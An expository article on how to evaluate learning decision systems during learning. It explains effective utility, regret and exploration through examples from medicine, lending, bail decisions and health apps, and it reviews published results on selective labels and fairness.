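# Measuring welfare while a decision system is still learning: effective utility and regret

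## Two times at which a learning system can be scored

A learning decision system makes choices about a stream of people or situations and uses the results of earlier choices to improve later ones. Examples include recommendation feeds, some clinical trials, tutoring software and health apps that decide when to send a reminder. An evaluator can score such a system during learning, when it makes real decisions with a rule it is still updating, or after learning, when the rule is final. The two scores can differ a good deal because people who arrive early get decisions from a system that has learned very little.

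### The learning loop

Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, explain the process with a doctor who treats one patient after another. Each patient arrives with a medical history and vital signs. The system feeds these into its policy, a rule that turns information about a person into a decision or into probabilities of decisions (such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another). After the patient is treated, the system records a result, such as whether the patient recovered, and updates the policy before the next patient arrives.

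In the notation of *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), round $t$ begins with a context $X_t$, the system draws an action $A_t$ from the policy $\pi_t(\cdot \mid X_t)$, and the environment returns a reward $R_t$. The policy has a subscript because it can change as the system learns, giving a sequence $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots, \pi_T$. If the system sees each person once, exactly one of these policies applies to each person. The reward measures utility, the quantity the decision maker tries to maximize, such as patients cured, loans repaid, or profit.

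The system observes only the result of the decision it made, a limitation called partial feedback. A doctor who prescribes one of two drugs learns how the patient did on that drug, but not how the patient would have done on the other. The problem is starker in lending because, as *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) points out, an applicant who is refused a loan has no opportunity to repay it, so the bank never learns whether the refusal was a mistake.

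Under partial feedback, a system that always takes the best-looking option can lock in an error. Foster and Rakhlin show this with two options. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 1 three-quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 3/4. Suppose the system tries each option once and from then on picks whichever has the higher average so far. One time in four, the second option gives 0 on its first trial. The system then never tries it again, because 0 is below the first option's average of 1/2, and it loses an average of 1/4 per round. If the system could see both rewards in every round, further results would correct the error.

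The remedy is exploration, which means making a decision partly to learn from its result, even when another decision looks better on present evidence. The simplest version, ε-greedy, picks an option at random in a small fraction ε of rounds and the best-looking option in the rest. Exploration lets the system recover from early bad luck, but a person who arrives in an exploring round may get a decision that the system rates below another option.

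### Bandits, contextual bandits and reinforcement learning

In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses among the same options and sees only the result of the option it chose. In the plain version, it knows nothing that distinguishes one case from the next. A contextual bandit first sees some facts about each case, so its policy can treat different people differently. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of choosing an advertisement to suit the web page where it will appear. In both settings, a decision has no effect on which case comes next. In reinforcement learning, a decision also changes later situations, as when a reminder sent to a phone this morning makes its owner more likely to ignore the one sent this afternoon.

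Many authors, but not all, treat bandits as the simplest kind of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does so, and also describes when a contextual bandit fits in practice. It usually fits an experiment that makes one decision per participant, but usually not an app that makes many decisions about the same participant, since each decision can change the participant's state before the next.

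### A worked example: 1,000 patients

Suppose treatment A succeeds for 50% of patients and treatment B for 60%. Nobody knows this at the start, and 1,000 patients receive treatment during the learning period. One design splits them equally between A and B. Another shifts patients towards B as results come in, so that 80% of the 1,000 receive it. The table below gives the expected results for both designs, and for the case where the doctors knew from the start that B was better.

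| Design | Patients on A | Patients on B | Successes during learning | Success rate of the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 500 | 500 | 250 + 300 = 550 | 60% |
| Shift towards B | 200 | 800 | 100 + 480 = 580 | 60% |
| B from the start | 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

Both learning designs end by recommending B. (With these numbers, the probability that chance puts A ahead is under 1% in each.) An evaluator who tests the two recommended policies on new patients will therefore find a 60% success rate for each and conclude that the designs are equally good.

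The two designs were not equally good for the 1,000 patients. The equal split put 300 more people on A than the shifting design did. Each of them had a chance of success ten percentage points lower than on B, which accounts for the 30 successes (300 × 0.10) that separate the designs. Partial feedback makes it impossible to identify the 30 patients, since a patient who failed on A might also have failed on B, but the loss still shows up in the averages. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) uses the term effective utility for the average utility per person actually obtained during learning. It was 0.55 under the equal split and 0.58 under the shifting design. Final-policy utility, the average if the policy reached at the end were applied to everyone, was 0.60 for both. Regret is the shortfall in successes compared with using B throughout, which was 50 for the equal split and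 20 for the shifting design.

Some experimenters explicitly aim to do well on both scores. In *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving*, Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues (2022) used survey answers to decide which charity to show each participant. They aimed both to get good outcomes for the participants and to collect data for learning a good rule to use afterwards.

### Why machine learning usually scores the final policy

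Most of machine learning developed around prediction, where the second score is the natural one. The evaluator sets aside part of the data, lets the program train on the rest, and scores the finished model on the held-out part. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split as the one simple trick the field depends on. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the hope is that the held-out cases will act as a fresh sample and so give a good estimate of how the model will do on new cases. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) says that researchers now justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best previous score on a benchmark.

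This procedure ignores how the model behaved during training, which is appropriate for a program that labels photographs. The training photographs already have labels, the program's guesses don't influence which ones it sees next, and a wrong guess during training affects nobody.

When researchers moved on to systems that act, they differed over which of the two scores to report. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes online returns, the reward a system collects while it learns, from offline returns, which researchers measure by pausing training at intervals and testing the current policy separately. Offline returns therefore leave out behaviour during learning. The paper warns that plots of the two can look alike although they measure very different things. In research on game-playing programs, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning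 Environment* (2017) proposed abolishing the separate test phase and reporting average performance over the last several games of training, so that a program has to play well while it is still learning. Losses early in training still count only if the researcher also reports the average at earlier points, which the paper recommends but does not require.

The time at which two learning methods are scored can reverse their ranking. In a standard teaching exercise, a simulated walker must get from a start to a goal beside a cliff. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for each fall, and it explores by making a random move 10% of the time. A method called Q-learning learns the shortest route, along the edge, while another called Sarsa learns a longer route further from it. Without the random moves, Q-learning has the better policy. While the random moves continue, its walker keeps falling off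 the cliff, so Sarsa collects more reward.

The main case in which scoring only the final policy does no harm is learning in simulation, where mistakes hurt nobody. Gazi and colleagues describe a program that beat champion human players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation, where it could crash as often as exploration required, and then deployed it as a fixed policy. The approach also relied on the game staying much the same from one race to the next, so that a policy learned beforehand remained good.

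Training a program on a bank's old lending records is harmless in the narrow sense that it changes none of the bank's past decisions. But the records show repayment only for applicants the bank accepted, and a test set held out from them has the same gap, which weakens the held-out score. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* compared the usual approach, training a predictor on such data, with learning a decision policy directly. The usual approach did worse when the predictions were imperfect, as they generally are. To fill the gap, the bank has to lend to some applicants its predictor would reject. The system is then learning on real applicants, so the score should include what happens while it learns.

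Health apps also have to do some of their learning on current users, because there is no faithful simulator of a person and earlier data go stale. HeartSteps, an app that sends walking suggestions, has gone through several versions. Gazi and colleagues list deployments with sedentary adults in the American Midwest, then adults in the Northwest with stage 1 hypertension, then adults in the Southwest with obesity. What the system learned about one group carries over only partly to the next. They add that methods with sound long-run guarantees can still perform very poorly at first, when data are scarce. Exploration can harm or burden users, or drive them away. Users who delete the app in the first week will be missing from any test that the developers later run on those who stayed, which inflates the final score.

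### Utility and welfare

Both scores are averages of utility, which is whatever the decision maker has chosen to count. Welfare is how well the people affected by the decisions fare. Utility measures welfare only if someone has defined it to do so.

In the example of the 1,000 patients, the system's utility is close to the patients' welfare because a success is a recovery, although a count of recoveries leaves out side effects and the burden of treatment. Utility and welfare differ more in lending. If a bank refuses an applicant who would have repaid, the bank loses some interest, while the applicant may lose a house or a business. A borrower who pays late and runs up fees for years can greatly increase the bank's utility. In the charity experiment, Athey and colleagues measured how participants felt about making a donation, as a stand-in for how much they would give. It is sensible for a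 fundraiser to try to increase this measure, but it is little evidence of whether the participants themselves were better off. Athey and colleagues note that protecting participants from poorly chosen options mattered less in their study than it would where treatments greatly affect people's lives.

A high effective utility does not by itself show that people did well during the learning period. If the owner of a recommendation feed measures utility in minutes of attention, a feed that quickly learns to hold attention scores well from the first week, whether or not its users are glad they spent their time that way.

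An average can also hide differences between patients, even when utility is the patient's own outcome. Patterson and colleagues observe that a system can maximise an average by treating some patients very well and others very poorly, and they suggest that in medicine it may be better to report the worst case. In the worked example, the shifting design had the higher average, but it still gave 200 people a treatment with a 50% chance of success while the other 800 received one with a 60% chance.

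## Effective utility: gains and losses made while a policy is trained

The term effective utility comes from work on systems that decide who gets a loan, a job or release from custody. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* defines it alongside the utility that the current policy achieves on a test set, and tracks both during learning.

### The two formulas

Let $x$ be what the decision maker knows about an applicant and $\pi(\text{accept} \mid x)$ the probability that policy $\pi$ accepts someone like that. $Y$ is the outcome after acceptance: 1 for a success, such as a repaid loan, and 0 for a failure. The number $c$, between 0 and 1, is the cost of accepting one person. The utility of the policy is

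$$u(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(\text{accept} \mid x)\,(P(Y=1 \mid x) - c)\big].$$

An accepted applicant who succeeds adds $1-c$, one who fails subtracts $c$, and a refused applicant adds nothing. This makes $c$ the break-even success rate. A lender with $c = 0.7$ gains 0.3 from each repaid loan and loses 0.7 from each default, so it profits from a group of borrowers only if more than 70% of them repay. If a lender knew every applicant's true chance of repaying, an optimal policy would be a cut-off that accepts exactly those applicants whose chance is at least $c$.

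The expectation runs over the whole population, whereas effective utility adds up what the decision maker actually got:

$$\hat u(t) = \frac{1}{N t} \sum_{t' \le t} \; \sum_{i \in \mathcal{D}^{t'}} (y_i - c).$$

At each step the system considers $N$ applicants, and $\mathcal{D}^{t'}$ is the set it accepted at step $t'$. The sum includes only the accepted applicants, but it is divided by the number of all applicants considered.

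Suppose a lender with $c = 0.7$ considers 100 applicants per step. Its first policy accepts 60 of them and 39 repay, for a total utility of 39 − 0.7 × 60 = −3. After an update, the second policy accepts 50 and 40 repay, for a total of 40 − 0.7 × 50 = 5. Effective utility after two steps is (−3 + 5)/200 = 0.01. If the second hundred applicants were typical, the second policy's utility on a test set would be about 0.05 per applicant.

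Each policy meets a new batch of applicants, so apart from chance $\hat u(t)$ is just the average of $u(\pi_1), \ldots, u(\pi_t)$. It therefore lags behind the test-set score for as long as the policy is improving. A method that starts badly and then overtakes its rival on the test set still has a deficit to work off before it leads on effective utility. (The gap between $\hat u(t)$ and the utility of the best policy, times the number of applicants, is the cumulative regret.)

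### What a refusal counts for

This formula measures utility to the decision maker. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula and calls it profit. For applicants, the most important assumption is that a refusal counts as zero. If the lender in the example refused a hundred people, its effective utility for that step would be the same whether all of them would have repaid or all would have defaulted.

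*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* considers a separate term for refusals but drops it, because computing it requires knowing how refused applicants would have turned out, unless the cost of refusal is the same for everyone. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, also calls the cost of rejection unknowable, but supposes that it is negative for the individual.

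If every refusal does the same amount of harm, that harm can be subtracted from $c$. For example, if each refusal does harm worth 0.2 on the lender's scale, the break-even success rate falls from 0.7 to 0.5. A public body that cared about refused applicants could therefore use the same formula with a lower $c$.

A cost that falls only on people who were refused and would have repaid is harder to handle, but it seems at least partly knowable. If the policy gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance, the lender can use the repayment rates of accepted applicants to estimate how many similar applicants who were refused would have repaid, although not which ones. Someone would still have to decide how bad a wrongful refusal is.

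### Selective labels, and cut-offs that stay wrong

Data have selective labels when an outcome appears only after one kind of decision. Besides lending, Wei gives the examples of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if it releases the defendant, and hiring, where an employer sees the job performance only of people it hired. Refusals provide no information in these cases, unlike in an ordinary bandit problem, where every choice provides some. The system can therefore discover that it accepted the wrong people, but it can't discover which refusals were mistakes.

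*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* shows (Proposition 1) that if a strict initial cut-off excludes a group whose true success rate is at least $c$, at least one of the rules that score best on the collected data is worse for the whole population than the best rule available. The data contain nobody from the excluded group, so a rule that keeps refusing them loses nothing on those data. Training might still happen to produce a better rule, but the data give no reason to prefer it.

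The second result (Proposition 2) concerns repeated retraining. An update is non-exploring if the new policy accepts nobody whom the old policy refused. If learning starts from a policy stricter than the best one and every update is non-exploring, the system never reaches the best policy. Some common learning methods, including boosted decision trees, change their rule only when it makes errors on the training data. If a lender uses one of these methods and all its accepted borrowers repay, there are no errors to learn from, so its cut-off does not change.

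The result also allows for updates that are only probably non-exploring. If each update has at most a probability $\delta$ of exploring, the chance of having found the best policy is at most the sum of these probabilities. With $\delta$ at 1%, that bound reaches 100% after 100 updates and is no longer informative. So "stays wrong forever" is a theorem only for learners that never (or almost never) extend acceptance downwards. Other learners may escape by extrapolating.

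Extrapolation can also make things worse, because retraining on accepted cases can move a model away from the truth. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs a case in which every applicant would succeed. Nine in ten applicants have the feature value −1 and the rest have +1. The model multiplies this value by a single number $\theta$, which can't be negative, and accepts anyone whose result is zero or more. If it were trained on everyone's outcomes, the model would set $\theta$ to zero and accept everyone. But if it starts with any positive $\theta$, it accepts only the +1 applicants, all of whom succeed, and retraining on them pushes $\theta$ as high as it will go. The model then gives the other 90% the worst risk rating it can, although none of them has been observed to fail. The model is artificially crude, since it has no constant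 term that could shift everyone's score.

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* illustrates the problem with a lending example that uses realistic numbers. The example uses the distribution of FICO scores, the standard American credit scores, in a population of 80% white and 20% black applicants. A new bank has the scores but doesn't know how they relate to repayment, and it needs 70% of its loans repaid ($c = 0.7$). It starts with a cut-off somewhere between 500 and 800, collects repayment data, and fits a logistic regression (a standard S-shaped curve for probabilities). It then lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying exceeds 70%. The experiment used 10,000 sampled scores for each starting cut-off and tested the learned rules on a million.

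When the initial cut-off was about 650 or higher, the learned rules were essentially useless, and more data of the same kind didn't help. This is probably because nearly everyone with a high score repays, so the data contain little information about the score at which repayment falls to 70%. The rules learned from the harshest initial cut-offs did achieve demographic parity, meaning equal acceptance rates for both racial groups, despite being essentially useless.

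More lenient initial policies led to nearly optimal rules. This seems to conflict with the paper's warning that no hard cut-off is safe, however low. In this example repayment rises steadily with a single score, so a curve fitted to people above the cut-off can predict repayment well for those just below it. With many features, or a less regular relationship, a lender has much less reason to trust that prediction.

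### Exploring policies

The proposed remedy is an exploring policy, one that gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. Accepting each applicant on a coin flip would qualify, but the paper rejects this as too costly for a lender and unethical for a court. The chance can be small, and the selection needn't be random, since accepting every $n$-th applicant regardless of score would also work. Data from any exploring policy are enough, in principle, to approach the best policy (Proposition 4 in the paper), provided the analyst gives more weight to accepted applicants who had a lower chance of acceptance. However, very small chances make the estimates noisy.

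Suppose a lender with $c = 0.7$ believes that half of a group would repay, so it expects to lose 0.2 on each loan to the group. If it accepts 5% of the group to explore, it expects to lose 0.01 per applicant. If 80% would actually repay, the exploratory loans make money, and the lender gains 0.1 per applicant once it has learned enough to accept everyone in the group.

The experiments used two versions, logistic and semi-logistic. The logistic policy turns an applicant's score into a probability of acceptance along an S-shaped curve that never reaches 0 or 1, so it refuses some applicants whom the model rates highly. Under selective labels these refusals are wasted, because a refusal produces no information. The semi-logistic policy avoids this by accepting everyone on the favourable side of the line and randomising only among the rest. But applicants on the favourable side contribute nothing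 to its update formula, so the policy can correct a mistaken acceptance there only indirectly, through what it learns about people below the line.

In simulations, both versions found good policies where cut-off rules did not. One simulated population had two ranges of scores worth accepting, with a dip in the success rate between them. The cut-off rules settled above the dip, at a score of about 5. They never received data from scores below about 4, so they never found the lower range. The exploring policies found it and ended at the best single cut-off. The cut-off rules came from logistic regression, which can extrapolate, so lock-in isn't confined to the learners covered by Proposition 2.

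Deliberate exploration may not always be necessary. In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) use the fact that past decisions often came from several people with different standards. One loan officer may have approved an applicant whom another would have refused, so the records contain some of the outcomes that a single cut-off would have hidden. Chen and colleagues work out when these differences are enough to determine a classifier's error rate exactly, and derive bounds for when they aren't. This approach doesn't require experimental decisions about new applicants. But if every officer refused a certain kind of applicant, the records contain no outcomes for them.

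### The COMPAS experiment

Exploration raises effective utility only if it leads to gains that exceed the losses made while exploring. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* tests whether it does, using records of offenders in Broward County, Florida. The authorities screened these offenders in 2013 and 2014 with COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compiled the records and added whether each person was rearrested within two years. In the experiment, accepting someone means releasing them, $c$ is 0.6, and learning runs for 200 steps.

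The published description defines $y = 1$ as rearrest. Under that definition, the utility formula gives +0.4 for releasing someone who is then rearrested and −0.6 for releasing someone who isn't, so the best policy would be to release the people most likely to reoffend. The doctoral thesis that includes this work, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, repeats the definition. Rateike and colleagues use the same data but code $Y = 1$ as no recidivism, which fits the formula. Most likely the description is a mistake and the experiment also coded $y = 1$ as no recidivism. A comparison of how well different methods learn from selective labels could be informative under either coding, but a higher score means a better release policy only if $y = 1$ means no recidivism.

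On the test set, the cut-off rules led slightly at first, but the exploring policies quickly overtook them. On effective utility, the exploring policies led only after about step 100. These are medians over 30 runs. Effective utility is a running average, so this lag is expected. The exploring policies also had smaller differences in release rates between white and other defendants throughout.

The paper concludes that early exploration brings higher profit even during training. That holds in this experiment, but only after a large number of decisions. The paper's settings list 64², or 4,096, decisions per step, so the exploring policies needed roughly 400,000 decisions to get ahead. The experiment reached that number by repeatedly drawing the same people from the records. A court or lender that handled far fewer cases, or whose population changed in the meantime, might never have made up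 the early losses. How soon exploring policies get ahead surely also depends on the update method, which was chosen here for simplicity, so the figure is not a general estimate.

The set-up also differs from a real deployment in two ways. First, all the methods started from a model trained on 500 examples without any further selection, whereas a real lender usually starts with outcomes only for people it has already accepted. Second, the experimenters treated the COMPAS records as the full truth about the population, although they acknowledge that the records probably suffered from selective labels too. People whom the courts kept in custody had less opportunity to be rearrested. According to the paper, finding out about the real population would require deploying the policy.

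### Unfairness also accumulates

An evaluator can average other quantities over the learning period in the same way. Rateike and colleagues do this for the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. They ran 200 steps with ten random seeds on three data sets: COMPAS, a set of credit records, and a health survey in which "success" means heavy use of health care. The initial policy was strict and revealed outcomes for only about 10–18% of applicants.

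Their own method, FairAll, also uses data on people with no recorded outcome, since a bank still knows a refused applicant's income and history. FairAll trains a neural network called a variational autoencoder to produce compact descriptions of applicants that are meant to carry no information about group membership, and then learns a policy from those descriptions. It can use people with no recorded outcome both in a preliminary phase, on a large file of people who may never have applied, and during the learning period, on refused applicants.

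The table gives average effective utility per 100 applicants, followed by the average parity gap in percentage points. The first two rows show results for the logistic exploring policy from *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, first without and then with a penalty for unequal acceptance.

| Method | COMPAS | Credit | Health survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring policy, no fairness penalty | 4.6 / 14.6 | 20.4 / 10.8 | 7.6 / 19.1 |
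| Exploring policy with fairness penalty | 3.6 / 10.8 | 19.4 / 10.2 | 6.8 / 11.0 |
| Autoencoder, people without outcomes in preliminary phase only | 2.3 / 10.7 | 16.3 / 10.0 | 5.6 / 10.3 |
| FairAll, without preliminary phase | 5.1 / 10.6 | 19.8 / 7.8 | 7.7 / 9.4 |
| FairAll, both phases | 6.2 / 10.4 | 20.3 / 8.2 | 8.0 / 10.1 |

Rateike and colleagues write that the full method consistently accumulates more utility and less unfairness than the others. The table supports a slightly weaker claim. On the credit data, the unpenalised policy matches the full method's utility to within the noise, and on two of the three data sets FairAll has a smaller gap without its preliminary phase than with it. The clearest result is that leaving refused applicants out of the learning lowers utility by between 2.4 and 4.0 units per 100 applicants.

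Rateike and colleagues also report test-set averages for the policies from steps 125 to 200, at the end of learning. For full FairAll, these late policies had a smaller parity gap than the one accumulated over the whole learning period: 4.3 points against 10.4 on COMPAS, 5.1 against 10.1 on the health survey, and 5.0 against 8.2 on the credit data. Utility showed no such regular pattern, as it was lower over the learning period on COMPAS (6.2 against 8.6) but slightly higher on the credit data (20.3 against 18.8). The comparison is rough, because the learning-period figures come from the training stream and the late-policy figures from held-out people. Still, someone who audited only the late policies would have put the gap at roughly half of what applicants experienced on average.

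The same late steps serve for a test of whether it is safe to stop learning. If policies keep changing from step to step, the quality of the final one depends on the moment someone happens to freeze it. Rateike and colleagues measure this with temporal variance, which for a quantity $M$ such as utility or the parity gap is

$$\text{TV}_M = \sqrt{\frac{1}{t_2 - t_1} \sum_{t=t_1}^{t_2} \big(M(\pi_t) - \mu_M\big)^2},$$

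where $\mu_M$ is the average of $M$ over the interval. (Despite the name, this is a standard deviation.) On COMPAS, the parity gap varied by 1.0 points for full FairAll and by 1.8 for the exploring policy with a fairness penalty. For the latter, with an average gap of 4.5, stopping a few steps earlier or later could make an appreciable difference to the people who then live under the policy.

A low temporal variance shows only that the policies have stopped changing much on that measure. Of the four methods tested this way on the credit data (all but the unpenalised policy), the one that ignored refused applicants during learning had the steadiest parity gap, but its average gap was larger than that of either version of FairAll. A cut-off locked in by selective labels would have a temporal variance of zero. Rateike and colleagues therefore report the average $\mu_M$ as well. Temporal variance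 is also calculated from totals, so it could miss a system that kept changing which individuals it accepted while the overall rates stayed the same.

### Putting the cost of learning into the objective

In all of these experiments effective utility is something the researchers report. The algorithms themselves aim at a policy that does well in the population, and what they lose on the way doesn't enter into their objective. Wei includes it. He considers a deliberately simple case, in which applicants are indistinguishable and share one unknown success rate $p$, and looks for the policy that maximises the discounted total

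$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, t_i\,(y_i - c)\right],$$

where $t_i$ is 1 if applicant $i$ is accepted and 0 otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$, just below 1, makes each applicant count slightly less than the one before.

What the decision maker knows at any point comes down to two numbers: $n$, the count of outcomes so far, and $\hat p$, the share of successes among them. (Both include a few imaginary cases that stand for the initial belief.) The value of being in that position satisfies

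$$V(n, \hat p) = \max\big\{\hat p - c + \gamma\,[\hat p\, V(n{+}1, \hat p^{+}) + (1-\hat p)\, V(n{+}1, \hat p^{-})],\; 0\big\},$$

where $\hat p^{+}$ and $\hat p^{-}$ are the updated estimates after a success and a failure. The first option is to accept, which brings an immediate expected gain or loss of $\hat p - c$ plus the value of knowing more. The second is to refuse, which is worth zero. A refusal leaves the decision maker's knowledge unchanged, so whoever finds it best to refuse once will refuse for ever.

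It can be right to accept at an expected loss. For example, suppose $c = 0.6$, $\gamma = 0.95$ and the initial belief is equivalent to one success in two cases. The first acceptance loses 0.1 on average. But it succeeds half the time, which raises the estimate to 2/3 and makes accepting everyone from then on worth 0.067/0.05 = 1.33. Discounted by one step and weighted by the 50% chance, that is 0.63, so accepting is worth at least 0.53 overall. If the estimate is still 50% after 100 outcomes, even learning $p$ exactly at the next step would be worth less than 0.01. That is too little to justify a loss of 0.1, so the best choice is to stop.

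Wei proves that this pattern is general. The optimal policy is a threshold on $\hat p$ that starts out lenient and rises towards $c$ as outcomes accumulate. A follow-up paper, *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021), derives how fast the threshold rises and extends the method to applicants with features. If there are finitely many kinds of applicant, the best policy uses a separate threshold for each. Otherwise a classifier supplies the estimates, and resampling the data indicates how uncertain they are. In his experiments on synthetic and real data, the policies for the finite case had consistently higher utility than the alternatives and no parameters to tune.

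The optimal policy here does not explore, and it can be permanently wrong. In the example above, if the first person accepted fails, the estimated success rate drops to 1/3 and the policy refuses everyone afterwards. If the true success rate is 80%, this happens one time in five. With separate thresholds for each kind of applicant, a bad start could shut out one kind while decisions about the others continue as normal.

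So the lock-in that *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* treats as a failure can be part of an optimal policy. The two papers give different weight to later applicants. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the hundredth applicant after the first has less than 1% of the first one's weight, so it makes little sense to accept losses now for knowledge that would benefit them. Wei also considers the undiscounted average reward over an endless sequence of applicants. Any finite loss from learning then averages out to zero, and the optimal policy gives everyone a positive chance of acceptance whatever the evidence so far, much as an exploring policy does. Effective utility over a fixed learning period lies between the two. It gives equal weight to everyone within the period and none to anyone after it.

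### When applicants respond to the policy

So far the population has stayed the same whatever the system did. In practice, applicants may change their behaviour to get accepted, and a loan can improve or damage someone's finances. The study of such effects is called performative prediction. A central result is that repeated retraining on fresh data converges to a stable model if the population reacts mildly enough. A stable model is the best fit to the population it brings about. The result assumes that the decision maker sees everyone's outcome.

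Valdrighi and colleagues drop that assumption. Their example with the +1 and −1 applicants shows that retraining on accepted cases alone can end as far from the stable model as the range of the parameters allows, even when nobody changes their behavior. They instead keep refused applicants in the training data and assume the worst about them within limits. They set these limits using accepted applicants with similar features and an assumed maximum rate at which the chance of success can change as features change.

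A lending simulation tested the robust method with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds of retraining. The method's results were close to those of a lender who could see every outcome, and it came closer to the stable model than training on accepted cases alone did. Errors of 50% in either direction in the assumed rate left the final loss unchanged at 0.336.

However, a lender with a strict cut-off can't learn that rate from the applicants it accepts. Valdrighi and colleagues treat the rate as known in their main experiments. Where they estimate it, they use a small set of randomly accepted applicants, which is itself a form of exploration. They don't study policies that explore throughout, or the social harm of deploying poor models in order to learn, and leave both to future work.

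The harm to borrowers could be large. In the simulation, an applicant with a less than even chance of repaying loses credit score after each round, and the drop is larger the more favourably the model rated them. If real lending works at all like this, a borrower who defaults on an exploratory loan will have a worse record when they next apply, but effective utility counts only the lender's loss of $c$.

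## Regret: the shortfall against the best policy

An effective utility of 0.55 could come from a system that learned badly or from one that learned well on a hard problem. If the best available treatment cures 90% of patients, a system that cured 55% during learning missed more than a third of the possible cures. If the best treatment cures 56%, the system did almost as well as possible. Regret separates these cases by comparing the system with the best policy. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) justifies the measure on the grounds that some problems allow higher rewards than others.

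### Definition and link to effective utility

Suppose $T$ people arrive one at a time and the system applies policy $\pi_t$ to person $t$. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy, cumulative regret is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(u(\pi^*) - u(\pi_t)\big).$$

Dividing by $T$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(\pi_t) = u(\pi^*) - \frac{R_T}{T}.$$

The left-hand side is effective utility with the chance variation in individual outcomes averaged out, so expected effective utility equals $u(\pi^*)$ minus expected regret per person. If the system handles $N$ people between updates, each policy counts $N$ times. In the 1,000-patient example, the equal split had a regret of 50, so its effective utility was 0.60 − 50/1,000 = 0.55.

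On a single problem, ranking learners by regret gives the same order as ranking them by effective utility, because $u(\pi^*)$ is the same for all of them. Regret is more informative for comparing results across problems or for knowing how much room for improvement was left.

Regret is hard to measure during learning because it depends on the best policy, which nobody knows yet. An operator can calculate effective utility from its own records but has to estimate regret. Researchers mostly compute regret in simulations, where they set the success rates themselves, or prove limits on it.

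The best policy also depends on which policies are allowed. One simulated population in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* has two ranges of scores worth accepting. A learner that settles on the best single cut-off for this population accumulates no further regret relative to other cut-offs, but it continues to accumulate regret relative to a policy that accepts both ranges.

### Gaps and uses

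In a plain bandit problem, the best policy is to give everyone the best option. Let $\mu_a$ be the average utility of option $a$ and $\mu^*$ that of the best one. The difference $\Delta_a = \mu^* - \mu_a$ is the option's gap. Each person who receives option $a$ adds $\Delta_a$ to the regret. Adding up by option instead of by person gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\mu^* - \mu_{A_t}\big] = \sum_{a} \Delta_a\, \mathbb{E}[N_a(T)],$$

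where $A_t$ is the option given to person $t$ and $N_a(T)$ is the number of people who receive option $a$. The learner can't change the gaps, so everything depends on how often it uses the inferior options.

### Explore, then commit

The simplest design is to try each option on a fixed number of people, then give everyone else the option that did better. A company does roughly this when it runs an A/B test, as does a health service when it adopts a treatment after a trial.

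Suppose treatment A succeeds for 50% of people, B succeeds for 60%, and 10,000 people need treatment. If the trial gives each treatment to $m$ people, expected regret has two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] = \underbrace{0.1\,m}_{\text{trial}} + \underbrace{0.1\,(10{,}000 - 2m)\,P(\text{A looks better})}_{\text{after committing}}.$$

The difference between the two observed success rates has mean 0.1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{(0.25 + 0.24)/m} = 0.7/\sqrt{m}$. Under a normal approximation, the probability that A looks better is $\Phi(-\sqrt{m}/7)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

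| People on each treatment in the trial | Chance of committing to A | Loss in trial | Expected loss afterwards | Expected regret | Expected effective utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.6% | 5 | 155 | 160 | 0.584 |
| 200 | 2.2% | 20 | 21 | 41 | 0.596 |
| 500 | 0.07% | 50 | 1 | 51 | 0.595 |

The short trial is cheap but too often picks the wrong treatment for the other 9,900 people. The long one almost never picks wrongly, but it gives 500 people the worse treatment to get there. (It also has the smallest simple regret, the loss per person under the policy chosen at the end, which is a different objective.)

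Expected regret here is lowest, at about 36, when the trial puts about 275 people on each treatment. But the planner would need to know the gap between the two success rates to calculate that length. If B succeeded for only 53%, the best trial would put about 1,000 people on each treatment. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, call fixed designs hopeless when the gap is unknown, because there is no reasonable way to set the length.

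The trial's length also has to grow with the number of people the result will affect. With 50 people on each treatment, the chance of committing to A stays at 15.6% however many people come afterwards, so a million people would lose about 15,600 successes on average. *Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation* (2018) proves that the worst-case regret of such designs grows in proportion to the number of people, $T$, if the trial length can't depend on $T$. Even when it can, worst-case regret grows at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$. The paper adds that this doesn't discredit randomised trials for other purposes.

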